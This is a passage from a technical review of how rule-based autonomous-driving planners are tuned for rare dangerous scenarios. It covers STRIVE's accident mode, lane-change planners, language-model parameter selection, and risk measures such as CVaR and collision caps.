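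Choosing at every step can also lower the score. On four of the 14 scenario types in Val14, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner because it sometimes switched to the weaker planner's proposal.

### Scenarios that no setting survives

Rempe and colleagues sorted their tuning scenarios by collision type and marked those in which every setting failed. The marked scenarios were the majority in each of three groups: head-on collisions, collisions with an adversary coming from behind, and collisions with one coming from the front right. The researchers attribute these failures to the planner's inability to change lanes, since the nuScenes lane graphs it uses contain no links between adjacent lanes.

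The setting hardly matters in a head-on scenario, because if an oncoming vehicle stays in the ego vehicle's lane, the two will collide whatever the ego vehicle's speed. Braking makes the collision later and less severe, but the collision still counts toward the collision rate.

A car approaching fast from behind leaves slightly more room. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s when another car comes up at 20 m/s, ten meters behind. Accelerating at 4.5 m/s², the highest value in the grid, the ego vehicle needs a lead of 11.1 meters to reach the other car's speed before it is hit. Every setting therefore fails, though the strongest acceleration would just suffice at a distance of 12 meters. A grid with higher limits would prevent the collision in such cases, but it would make the planner even more aggressive.

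Many of these scenarios still pass STRIVE's solvability filter, because its search can take the ego vehicle off the planner's fixed path. If a scenario is solvable but all 432 settings fail, that is a sign that the planner lacks a maneuver. Further tuning is a waste of time there, but the developer can use the scenario to decide what to build next. Rempe and colleagues recommend using the collision types this way, though they report no results for a version of their planner that can change lanes.

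### Giving the planner more room

PDM-Closed can't change lanes. It scored 42 out of 100 on interPlan, compared with 92 on Val14. Hallgarten and colleagues report that it never reached the goal lane in the 30 scenarios that required a lane change. It still scored 62 in those scenarios because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane.

*AGENTS-LLM* widened the range of lateral offsets from one meter to four, enough to move the car roughly a lane's width to the side. *RAD-LAD* went further with a new rule-based planner, RAD. PDM-Closed looks up its possible paths once, when the scenario starts, and all 15 of its proposals follow them. RAD searches the map again at every time step from the car's current position, and adds the centerlines of neighboring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic.

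| | Val14 | interPlan, the 50 scenarios with obstacles or pedestrians | interPlan, all 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | about 30 | 42 |
| PDM-Closed with offsets up to 4 m | 90.8 | 51.9 | not published |
| RAD | 92.3 | not published | 72 |

The "about 30" is the average of Hallgarten and colleagues' scores for the five scenario types concerned. It comes from a different set of runs than the 51.9, but a difference of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The wider offsets may have lowered the Val14 score by a point or two.

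Changing the offset let PDM-Closed pass an obstacle that blocks the lane, a maneuver it didn't have before. This could still be called a change of setting, since an offset is only a number. Whether any setting can handle a scenario therefore depends on which numbers the developer treats as adjustable and how far the grid extends.

RAD's 30-point gain on interPlan is larger than any gain from tuning in the studies so far. On Test14-hard in reactive traffic, RAD scored 80.5 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2, so RAD closed about half the gap to the recorded human drivers' 86.0. *RAD-LAD* attributes this gain to RAD's ability to change lanes and replan its route.

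It is less clear how much of this is due to lane changes. RAD also considers typical trajectories taken from human driving, rewards getting closer to the destination, and relaxes the rules against leaving the road or driving against traffic when the way is blocked. In a test on a separate set of nuPlan scenarios, replanning the route raised the score from 92.75 to 93.92 and the human trajectories raised it to 94.40, but the neighboring lanes added only 0.11 more. On a separate set of interPlan scenarios, the reward for approaching the destination accounted for six points and the relaxed rules for almost three. Neither test measured what the neighboring lanes contribute on interPlan, where they should matter most.

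*RAD-LAD* also states that RAD drives slightly better than PDM-Closed in ordinary traffic, but it gives two different Val14 scores for PDM-Closed, 92.12 and 93.20. RAD is 0.2 points ahead of the first and 0.9 behind the second. Both differences are small compared with the gains in difficult traffic, and there is no sign of a trade-off like the one Rempe and colleagues found.

Adding lane changes can also make a planner less safe. Hallgarten and colleagues tested the plain IDM planner with the addition of MOBIL, a simple rule for deciding when a lane change is safe. The share of lane-change scenarios in which the planner reached the goal lane rose from 0% to 52%, but the share without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. The overall interPlan score stayed at 31. Some of the collisions happened because the controller made the car swing from side to side while merging, others because the planner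 wrongly predicted that cars coming up from behind would brake. A new maneuver also adds parameters to tune, such as the gap a car needs before it changes lanes.

A developer can also leave the rule-based planner unchanged and add a second planner for situations it can't handle. The hybrid planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) runs PDM-Closed until all 15 proposals score zero, meaning that each would crash, leave the road or make no progress. It then switches to a learned planner, which drives more assertively but does not account for comfort or staying in its lane.

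## Can a planner switch settings when a situation turns dangerous?

A developer can give one planner a second setting for difficult situations instead of adding a second planner. Rempe and colleagues call their second setting the accident mode. The planner uses its regular-tuned setting most of the time and switches to the accident mode when a collision seems likely. If the switch works, the planner drives aggressively in near-crashes, where this helps, but not in ordinary traffic.

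### STRIVE's accident mode

Rempe and colleagues tuned the planner's accident mode only on challenging scenarios. A neural network, built much like their traffic model, selects the planner's setting by classifying the ego vehicle's situation as regular or accident-prone. Its inputs are the last two seconds of every vehicle's motion and the map around each vehicle. The researchers trained the network on ordinary nuScenes recordings and more than 1,000 collisions generated by attacking several versions of the rule-based planner and the Replay planner.

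For comparison, they built an oracle version that knows in advance when the collision is due and switches to the accident mode two seconds earlier. The table compares both versions with the two planners that use a single setting:

| | Regular-tuned | One setting tuned on both kinds | Learned switch | Oracle switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, regular | 4.6% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Collision rate, challenging | 68.6% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
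| Speed at impact, challenging | 10.48 m/s | 13.88 m/s | 10.86 m/s | 10.40 m/s |
| Acceleration, regular | 1.96 m/s² | 2.29 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | 1.96 m/s² |
| Acceleration, challenging | 2.26 m/s² | 2.50 m/s² | 2.55 m/s² | 2.39 m/s² |

The learned switch lowered the collision rate in challenging scenarios by 14.3 percentage points and left the rate in regular scenarios unchanged. Rempe and colleagues call its performance "near-optimal" because it matched the oracle on both rates. But the oracle is optimal only for a planner that switches exactly two seconds before the collision. Switching earlier might have prevented more collisions.

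The slightly higher acceleration in regular scenarios, 2.02 instead of 1.96 m/s², suggests that the network sometimes chose the accident mode in ordinary traffic. If the accident mode accelerates as hard in regular scenarios as the setting tuned on both kinds of scenario, the planner used it roughly a fifth of the time. The accident mode may well accelerate harder, and then the share would be smaller.

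### Why did a single setting avoid more collisions?

Oddly, the planner with one setting for all scenarios collided slightly less often in challenging scenarios than the planners with a specialized accident mode. Chance could easily explain this difference, which would be a single collision if the test set had only about 35 scenarios.

Late switching is another possible explanation. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s, and the accident mode raises its maximum acceleration from 3.0 to 4.5 m/s², with a maximum speed of 20 m/s. Two seconds after the switch, the car can be at most 3 meters farther along than it would be without switching, which is less than its own length. After three seconds, it could be 5.4 meters farther along. A planner that uses the robust setting from the start has the whole scenario to get out of the way.

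The single setting may also have been luckier, since none of the attacks that produced the challenging scenarios targeted it. They did target the regular-tuned setting, which a switching planner uses until it switches, so that planner may already be heading for the collision when the accident mode takes over. If so, the 54.3% is better evidence of the ability to escape a collision than the 51.4%.

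The switching planner's collisions were also less severe. If every collision happened at the average speed, its total impact energy would be about 15% lower than the regular-tuned planner's, while the single setting's would be about 30% higher. A developer who cares about injuries would probably accept one more collision for that reduction in impact energy.

### What can go wrong with a switch

The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, between how a situation develops and the changes the controller assumes, as a fundamental problem in planning for uncertain events. With two driving modes, this mismatch can take several forms.

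If the network misses a danger, the car drives as it would have without an accident mode, so the miss adds no new risk. A late switch loses some of the accident mode's benefit and may do harm, for example if the car starts to accelerate when only braking could still help. A false alarm puts the car into the accident mode in ordinary traffic, which that mode wasn't tuned for. The planner may also switch back and forth between modes, making the car alternately accelerate and hold back.

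False alarms deserve the most attention because ordinary traffic is so much more common than danger. In this invented example, one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the network detects 90% of the dangerous situations but also raises an alarm in 5% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 situations, the result is:

| | Situations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 4,995 |
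| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

About 98% of the alarms occur in ordinary traffic. To cut that share to 50% at the same detection rate, the network would have to raise false alarms in at most 0.09% of ordinary situations.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described the same problem for systems that warn human drivers. Because collisions are so rare, most alarms can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. A human driver can ignore a false alarm, but if a planner switches settings automatically, every false alarm changes how the car drives.

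Whether the switch is worthwhile therefore depends on how the accident mode drives in ordinary traffic. Suppose it prevents a collision in 15% of the dangerous situations where it is active, or between 13 and 14 collisions in the example. One extra collision in every 370 false alarms would cancel that benefit. In STRIVE, the setting tuned on both kinds of scenario added 1.4 collisions per 100 regular scenarios. At that rate, the 4,995 false alarms would cause about 70 collisions. STRIVE's rates are far too high for real roads, partly because of log replay, and a brief false alarm should do less harm than a whole scenario in the wrong mode. But the accident mode was tuned without any regular scenarios, so it could also drive worse in ordinary traffic than the setting tuned on both.

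Rempe and colleagues don't report how the accident mode performs on its own in ordinary traffic, or how often the network misses dangers or raises false alarms. The unchanged collision rate of 4.6% is reassuring, but if it comes from only about 216 scenarios, it can't rule out that one in several hundred false alarms causes a collision.

The network's training could also make it too quick to raise an alarm on the road. Training gives extra weight to whichever is rarer in the data, regular or collision scenarios. If the two kinds end up counting equally, the network's estimates suit traffic in which half of all situations are dangerous. In traffic where one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, an estimate of 95% would then correspond to an actual probability of less than 2%. A developer can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before the planner switches settings, but the planner would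 then miss more dangers.

The network may also have learned to recognize generated traffic rather than danger. Its ordinary examples are recordings, while the traffic in its dangerous examples mostly follows trajectories from STRIVE's decoder, which may be smoother or differ in some other way unrelated to danger. The test scenarios have the same difference. A fairer test would include generated scenarios without danger, to see whether the network classifies them as dangerous too.

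### Preventing flicker without reacting too late

STRIVE's planner replans five times a second, so in a borderline situation the mode could in principle change with every plan. Planners that choose among paths have a similar problem. *FORTE* (2026), a method for planning around moving obstacles, notes that always taking the lowest-risk path can make a planner alternate between different ways around the obstacles. FORTE therefore keeps the previous path as long as its risk stays below a threshold. Otherwise, it tries a path that goes around the obstacles in the same way, and takes the lowest-risk path overall only if that one is also too risky.

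*ExecDiffuser* favors trajectories that agree with the previous one, but only while the previous one remains suitable. This matters in an emergency, when sticking to an outdated plan can be dangerous.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* is closer to STRIVE's switch because it alternates between two safety filters, one permissive and one conservative. A safety filter is a program that corrects unsafe control commands. The 2025 framework switches to the conservative filter when a sliding window contains too many risky time steps, and also uses it when the permissive filter finds no feasible command.

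A similar count could help STRIVE's planner. Suppose the network has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and a 90% chance of detecting a danger, and the planner switches only after three alarms in the last five steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false switch in any five steps would drop to about 0.1%, and the chance of detecting a danger would rise to 99%. However, the planner would switch at least 0.4 seconds after the first alarm, and a car moving at 10 m/s travels 4 meters in that time.

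The real improvement would be much smaller, because the network's input covers two seconds of traffic and consecutive inputs overlap by 90%. If the network classifies a harmless situation as dangerous once, it will probably do so several times in a row.

### Using the planner's own score as an alarm

A planner that scores its own plans already has a rough measure of danger. Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ASSIST*, used the scores from PDM-Closed to decide when to ask a language model for new parameter values:

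1. PDM-Closed generates and scores its 15 proposals as usual.
2. If the best score is too low, the language model receives a text description of the scene, including the recent positions and speeds of the other road users, and the scores so far.
3. The language model suggests new values for parameters such as the minimum gap, the time gap and the maximum acceleration.
4. PDM-Closed plans again with these values and scores the result.
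5. If the score is still too low, steps 2 to 4 repeat, with at most four requests per time step. The planner then takes the best proposal it has found.

Sharan and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model writes the trajectory itself. The scores on Val14 were:

| | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed alone | 92.51 | 91.79 |
| Language model chooses parameter values | 93.05 | 92.20 |
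| Language model writes the trajectory | 90.11 | 90.32 |

Choosing parameters worked better than writing trajectories, probably because PDM-Closed still made sure that the result was drivable. Dangerous events, which include crashes, near collisions and excessive acceleration, fell by 11%. But PDM-Closed already had few failures on Val14, and the improvement in the collision score is equivalent to about three of the 1,114 scenarios. Some of the gain may come simply from having another try, so measuring the language model's contribution would require comparing it with new parameter values drawn at random at the same moments.

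Sharan and colleagues found that the lowest score PDM-Closed predicted during a scenario was a relatively reliable sign of a poor final result, so a low score seems to work fairly well as a warning. But the prediction assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. A car that is about to swerve into the ego vehicle's path looks harmless until it begins to turn, so the warning could come late in the situations that STRIVE generates.

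The same weakness appeared when Sharan and colleagues left out the language model and let PDM-Closed choose among 8,505 combinations of parameter values at every step. Its score under log replay fell from 92.51 to 77.78. The car made more progress, but the share of scenarios in which it kept a safe time to collision fell from 93% to 63%. With so many proposals, the planner is likely to find one that looks excellent only because the prediction is wrong. A planner therefore can't get close to the per-scenario best just by trying more settings as it drives, because it also needs to predict better what each setting will lead to.

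Another obstacle was that the language models of the time were too slow for urgent decisions, as Sharan and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated the running time with Llama 2, an open model, which took three seconds to suggest one set of values. A car at 10 m/s travels 30 meters in that time, and the planner may need to make up to four requests.

### Letting a language model choose the mode

Newer systems respond faster. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses between a fast mode and a careful one, once a second and whenever the car detects an obstacle. The fast mode treats other cars as points and picks from a set of sampled paths, while the careful mode plans using the cars' full shapes. The vehicle's controls run separately, at up to 100 times a second, so the car can steer and brake without waiting for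 the language model.

In a simulated overtaking test with 20 runs per condition, the fast and careful modes both succeeded in every run against one car. Against five cars, the fast mode succeeded once and the careful mode 19 times.

To test the switch, Li and colleagues compared the language model's choices with an expert's on hundreds of examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the expert 48% of the time on its own and 97% of the time when it was also given similar cases from a database of driving experience. If the 97% agreement rate also held on their simulated Macau racetrack, a switch that runs once a second would disagree with the expert about eight times per lap.

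With the switch, the car's best lap took 269 seconds and included one collision. A planner that always calculated with full shapes took 526 seconds and had no collisions. Racing allows a collision as long as the car can continue, so the faster lap justifies one there, but it would not on a road. The language models also took up to half a second to begin answering. A car at the lap's average speed travels about 12 meters in that time.

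In Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system, the passenger must confirm each change the language model proposes to the cost weights before it takes effect. This is sensible for changing the driving style but rules out using the method in emergencies.

One of their experiments nevertheless shows how switching can help and how the wrong mode can fail. The car had to join a main road from a ramp, first giving way to an uncooperative vehicle and then accelerating to the speed of the traffic. The language model wrote a cautious set of weights from a description that put safety first, and an assertive set from a description saying that the car had already merged and faced no immediate risk. With the cautious weights alone, the car merged safely but then drove too slowly. With the assertive weights alone, it collided with the other vehicle. When the planner switched from the cautious weights to the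 assertive ones after giving way, it did both parts well.

In this case, the dangerous phase required caution, whereas STRIVE's robust setting drives more aggressively. A single accident mode may therefore be too crude, since the car must hold back in some dangers and get out of the way in others. It is also unclear from the experiment how the planner would recognize each phase. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues suggest that a person or a scene classifier could supply the right description, and they leave automatic scene descriptions to future work.

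Rewriting the weights doesn't always change the driving as intended, either. In a different merging test, the car accelerated slightly more and steered faster after the passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy" than after the passenger reported feeling better. It accelerated as much after "Be conservative" as after "We are very late, please be quick". The differences are small, and surrounding traffic limited what the car could do, but the results show why developers should test the resulting driving and not just check that the weights look reasonable.

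### Choosing from settings that are all safe

Another approach is to make a wrong choice less harmful. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control* uses Bayesian optimization to build a catalog of Pareto-optimal weight sets for its path-following controller. Some sets are best on straights, others in curves, and a few are compromises. Every set must keep the car within its physical limits and close to its path on the whole track, including sections where another set would do better.

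A neural network trained by reinforcement learning then picks a set from the catalog every 1.6 seconds. It receives the car's speed, its recent errors, and the speeds and turns planned for the next three seconds. During training, it gets a higher reward the more closely the car follows the planned path and speed.

On a simulated racetrack, the trained network beat every fixed set of weights in the catalog. It kept the car about as close to its path as the best set for path tracking, and its largest speed error was about as small as that of the best set for speed. It also beat the fixed sets on a track that neither the optimization nor the training had used. Even before training, when the network's choices were essentially arbitrary, the car drove about as well as it did with weights tuned by an expert.

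STRIVE's accident mode has no such protection, but a developer could add it by considering only settings whose collision rate in regular scenarios stays below some limit. False alarms would then do less harm, but the accident mode would probably help less in dangerous traffic, because the limit might exclude the settings that most often avoid collisions there.

The success on the racetrack is little evidence that the network can recognize danger. The network receives the coming curves in advance as part of the planned trajectory, and there is no other traffic. A planner on the road gets no such warning that a car is about to swerve. If it could choose settings only every 1.6 seconds, it could also travel up to 16 meters at 10 m/s before it could switch.

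Written rules can also switch settings. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tests a planner that changes its cost weights and safety parameters depending on whether it detects a situation for overtaking, following or stopping. The rules that Sun and colleagues added to Apollo work similarly. A developer can read such a rule and work out when it will apply, which is much harder with a neural network. However, someone has to anticipate each kind of situation.

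### Retuning between drives

All these planners change their settings while they drive. A developer can also retune a planner between drives, using the results of earlier ones. The planner then doesn't have to detect danger within a fraction of a second, and the developer can test the new setting before any car uses it. But if retuning produces a single setting, that setting again has to work in both ordinary and dangerous traffic.

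*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to retune the cost weights of Frenetix, a planner that samples many trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. In the largest test, with 400 simulated scenarios, the collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. The share of successful runs rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, so the planner didn't avoid collisions merely by failing to make progress.

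However, the language model seems to have made one good general correction to the hand-set defaults rather than adapting them to the individual test results. Gao and colleagues ran 15 rounds of tuning, three for each of five batch sizes between 50 and 400 scenarios, and every round produced the same weights. Because the weights weren't fitted to the quirks of a particular batch, the selection bias that affects a grid search is less of a concern. A grid search on the same scenarios would show whether the language model found a good setting or just a better one than the defaults. The other vehicles in these tests didn't react to the ego vehicle, so some of the gain could disappear in reactive traffic.

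*Self-Evolutionary Replanning for Failure-Aware Motion Planning* (2026) describes a method that retunes a navigation planner after failures. It updates the planner's parameters and cost weights using camera images of the failure, the failure's outcome and a record of recent adjustments. This suits a robot that gets stuck and can try again. For a car, the most important failures are collisions, so the method would have to learn from simulation or near misses.

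## How much weight should rare dangerous scenarios get?

A developer who pools regular and challenging scenarios and keeps the setting with the fewest collisions has already decided how much danger counts, perhaps without noticing. The collision rate over the whole pool is

$$R(\theta) = (1-w)\,R_{\text{reg}}(\theta) + w\,R_{\text{chal}}(\theta), \qquad w = \frac{N_{\text{chal}}}{N_{\text{reg}}+N_{\text{chal}}}$$

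Here $R_{\text{reg}}$ and $R_{\text{chal}}$ are the collision rates of setting $\theta$ on regular and challenging scenarios, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ and $N_{\text{chal}}$ are the numbers of each. The weight $w$ is the share of challenging scenarios in the pool.

Rempe and colleagues used 800 regular scenarios but didn't report how many challenging ones they added. If they had added 118, roughly the number of solvable collisions from their attack on the default setting, $w$ would have been 13%. Generating twice as many would have raised it to 23%. That could have changed the winning setting, even though real traffic would have been no more dangerous.

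### Weighting by real frequency

One principled choice is to set $w$ to the share of real situations that are accident-prone. The formula then estimates the collision rate on the road, so minimizing it keeps total collisions as low as possible, whatever situations they happen in.

STRIVE's rates show how much depends on this share. Compared with the regular-tuned planner, the planner tuned on both kinds of scenario had 1.4 more collisions per 100 regular scenarios and 17.2 fewer per 100 challenging ones. The two effects cancel when

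$$1.4\,(1-w) = 17.2\,w, \qquad w = \frac{1.4}{1.4+17.2} \approx 7.5\%$$

Tuning on both kinds therefore reduces the total only if more than about 7.5% of situations are accident-prone. Compared with the planner that has a separate accident mode, the break-even share rises to 1.4/(1.4 + 2.9), or about 33%, because that planner had no extra collisions in regular scenarios and only 2.9 more per 100 challenging ones.

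| Share of accident-prone situations | Regular-tuned | Tuned on both kinds | With accident mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The share in the first row comes from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, which cites it as an upper limit on the fraction of real driving time that involves safety-critical interactions. At that share, tuning on both ordinary and dangerous scenarios would add about 270 collisions in ordinary driving for every one it prevents in a dangerous situation.

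Adding 65 challenging scenarios to a tuning pool of 800 regular ones gives the challenging scenarios a weight of 7.5%. A developer who uses every scenario the generator produces can easily give them a weight several hundred times their share of real driving.

### Why the break-even figures settle little

The formula should use the share of real situations that resemble STRIVE's challenging scenarios, which nobody has measured. Scenarios built to make one planner crash aren't a sample of real dangers. The 0.03% figure isn't quite right either, because it is a share of time rather than of scenarios. An eight-second scenario is dangerous even if the danger lasts only a second or two, so the share of dangerous scenarios would be somewhat higher.

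The regular collision rate of 4.6% is also far from realistic, since it means the car would crash about once every three minutes. Collisions that happen under every setting cancel out when comparing two planners, so the break-even share depends only on the difference of 1.4 points. But that difference may come from three collisions, and if log replay caused one of them, the break-even share would drop from 7.5% to about 5%.

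The 33% figure is even less reliable, because the gap between the two planners in challenging scenarios may come from a single collision. If they had tied in those scenarios, tuning on both kinds of scenario would have been the worse choice at any share of challenging scenarios below 100%.

The largest omission is severity. One can repeat the calculation with each collision weighted by the published average speed at impact, or by the square of that speed as a measure of energy:

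| What the developer adds up | Tuning on both kinds beats regular tuning above | It beats the accident mode above |
|---|---|---|
| Number of collisions | 7.5% | 33% |
| Speed at impact | 68% | never |
| Square of speed at impact | never | never |

The last row is approximate because it uses the square of the average speed. By that measure, tuning on both kinds of scenario raised the total harm in regular scenarios by 86%, in addition to the rise of about 30% in challenging ones. No weight on dangerous scenarios could then justify this setting, because it does worse in those too.

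### Worst cases, tails and caps

An average lets many harmless scenarios make up for a few terrible ones. A developer who finds this unacceptable could minimize the worst outcome instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{i}\; c(\theta, s_i)$$

This doesn't work when $c$ only records whether the car collides, because a single scenario in which every setting collides gives them all the same worst outcome. A more useful version compares whole groups of scenarios and minimizes the larger of $R_{\text{reg}}$ and $R_{\text{chal}}$. This gives priority to the kind of traffic that the planner handles worst, however rare it is. Among STRIVE's planners, the one tuned on both kinds does best by this measure, and its higher collision rate is 51.4%. It would still do best if its collision rate in ordinary traffic rose to 50%.

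Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is roughly the average cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the definition for a random cost $f$:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(f) = \inf_{\beta}\;\Bigl\{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f-\beta,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

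For the worst 1%, $\alpha$ is 0.99. The best $\beta$ is then the cost that only about 1% of outcomes exceed, and the second term adds the average amount by which they exceed it. CVaR protects against rare but severe outcomes without letting a single scenario determine the result.

Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A car drives at 15 m/s toward pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 meters ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows down gently, there is a further 0.9% chance that a pedestrian takes this as an invitation to cross. The cost of a collision is the square of the speed at impact:

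| | Car keeps its speed | Car slows gently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average cost | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

Slowing down makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe. It looks much worse on average and over the worst 1% of outcomes, but better over the worst 0.1%. The ranking changes at about the worst 0.13%. A developer who adopts CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, therefore still has to choose that fraction, and the choice can decide the result.

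In the example, the car can also avoid every collision by stopping hard or moving a meter to the side, though this worsens comfort, traffic flow or lane keeping. But the example has no oncoming traffic, unlike the incident in Romania that Wongpiromsarn based it on, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

CVaR needs a graded cost like this one. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, a setting with collision rate $p$ has a CVaR of $p/(1-\alpha)$, up to a maximum of 1. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, collision rates of 4.6% and 6.0% give CVaRs of 0.46 and 0.60, so the ranking stays the same. Over the worst 1%, both CVaRs are 1, and the developer can't use them to compare the settings.

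Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a related result for programs that sort data into classes. An imaginary opponent reweights the data, within some limit, to make the error rate as high as possible. All errors count equally, so the opponent can only raise the rate by shifting weight from correct answers to errors, and this worst-case rate rises and falls with the ordinary error rate. Choosing parameters by either rate therefore gives the same result, unless the worst-case rate reaches 100%.

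The same mathematics applies when a planner is scored only on whether it collides. To make tuning more robust, a developer has to grade collisions by severity or restrict the opponent to reweighting whole groups of scenarios, such as all the challenging ones.

Some planners now use tail risk while they drive. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a learned planner that scores each candidate trajectory under several ways the traffic could develop. The final score is the average minus two penalties, one for how far the worst scores fall below the average and one for how much the scores vary. A rule-based planner could rank its candidates the same way, but the size of each penalty would be another parameter to tune.

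A developer can also treat ordinary driving as a limit rather than as something to trade away:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R_{\text{chal}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{reg}}(\theta) \le c$$

The cap $c$ protects ordinary driving directly. The best choice is the STRIVE planner with the accident mode under a cap of 5%, and the planner tuned on both kinds under a cap of 6%. The developer doesn't need to know how common dangerous situations are, which is a major advantage because that number is so uncertain.

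But checking the cap takes many ordinary scenarios. If the regular-tuned planner collided in 10 of 216, the 95% confidence interval for its true collision rate would be about 2.5% to 8.3%, too wide to confirm that it meets a 5% cap.

Wongpiromsarn uses thresholds for a similar purpose. Any risk below its threshold counts as zero, so the planner does not give up comfort or lane keeping to reduce a collision risk that is already acceptable.

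### Should danger count for more than its share?

The clearest reason to give dangerous scenarios extra weight is that collisions in them are more severe. The regular-tuned planner collided at an average of 10.5 m/s in challenging scenarios and 4.6 m/s in regular ones, a difference of about five times in energy. A developer could therefore count each collision in a dangerous scenario about five times. That is far less than the factor of 270 that tuning on both kinds of scenario would need if 0.03% of scenarios were dangerous.

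Public trust is another reason. A crash in which the car makes no attempt to escape may damage trust in a company more than several scrapes in slow traffic. The effect is hard to quantify, and a car that surges into every gap may also reduce trust.

If 0.03% of scenarios are dangerous, a random set of 800 has only about a one-in-five chance of containing one. This is a good reason to generate more dangerous scenarios, but the developer doesn't have to give them more weight in the final choice. They can measure $R_{\text{chal}}$ on hundreds of generated scenarios and then multiply it by a small $w$, as long as they keep the two collision rates separate until then.

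The main argument against giving dangerous scenarios extra weight is that ordinary driving makes up nearly all of the distance a car covers. A small increase in risk there can outweigh a large improvement in emergencies, and every passenger gets a rougher ride.

The other objection is that the attacks may be unrealistic. STRIVE deliberately relaxes its realism terms for the adversary, so some of the danger that a planner learns to escape may hardly exist on real roads. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives a lower limit on how well a planner trained against generated attacks will perform in real traffic:

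$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\gamma\,V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}]}$$

$J$ is the planner's expected total reward, $V_{\max}$ is the highest value it can reach, and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the generated traffic departs from the model of normal traffic, and a good result against the attacks guarantees less as this departure grows.

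In practice the limit guarantees very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the subtracted term exceeds $V_{\max}$ once $D_{\text{KL}}$ reaches about 0.00005, and almost any effective attack will differ from normal traffic by more than that. Evidence for training on attacks therefore has to come from experiments.

Capping ordinary collisions and using a severity-weighted measure of danger seems easier to defend than choosing any single value of $w$. Developers must still judge how much ordinary risk is acceptable, but they have far more data on ordinary driving than on emergencies.

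### A calibration from 2016

Developers had to choose weights long before they had generators like STRIVE. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) tuned a rule-based highway planner for several mixtures of safety and speed. They used simulation, citing an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show they are as reliable as human drivers.

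The planner chooses among seven actions, such as braking hard or changing lanes. It scores all 49 sequences of two actions and carries out the first action of the best sequence. If another car is too close, it falls back on a simple braking rule. Li and colleagues tuned two parameters: how much the first action counts relative to the second, and the length of the zone in which another car triggers the braking rule. They maximized

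$$R_{\text{obj}} = -p_1\,\bar{c} + p_2\,\frac{\bar{v}-62}{98-62}$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average speed in km/h, which could range from 62 to 98. The violation rate $\bar{c}$ is the share of 200-second runs in which another vehicle entered a safety zone around the car. The weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ set the importance of safety and speed.

When safety got all the weight and there were 20 cars in the traffic, the best setting had a ratio of 2.5 between the two actions and a zone of 23 meters. Its violation rate was 27.5%, compared with 31.8% for the original ratio of 2 and zone of 21 meters. The safer setting thus switched to braking slightly earlier, whereas STRIVE's robust setting drove faster.

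Li and colleagues repeated the search with all the weight on speed and with two mixtures that favored safety over speed, 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.4. They plot the reward for each case but give the best values as numbers only for the search with all the weight on safety.

With a 0.7 to 0.3 mixture, avoiding one percentage point of violations is worth 0.84 km/h of average speed. With a 0.6 to 0.4 mixture, it is worth 0.54 km/h. A setting that lowers the violation rate by 4.3 points, as the safety search did, but makes the car 3 km/h slower would raise the reward under the first mixture and lower it under the second. A seemingly minor change in the weights can therefore change which setting is selected.

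### Do learned planners face the same trade-off?

Several 2026 studies trained learned planners on dangerous scenarios and tested them in ordinary and dangerous traffic. The table compares these planners with ones trained without those scenarios. The first row gives driving scores, where higher is better, and the others give collision rates.

| Study | Ordinary, without | Ordinary, with | Dangerous, without | Dangerous, with |
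|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World Models as Adversaries* (score) | 90.0 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
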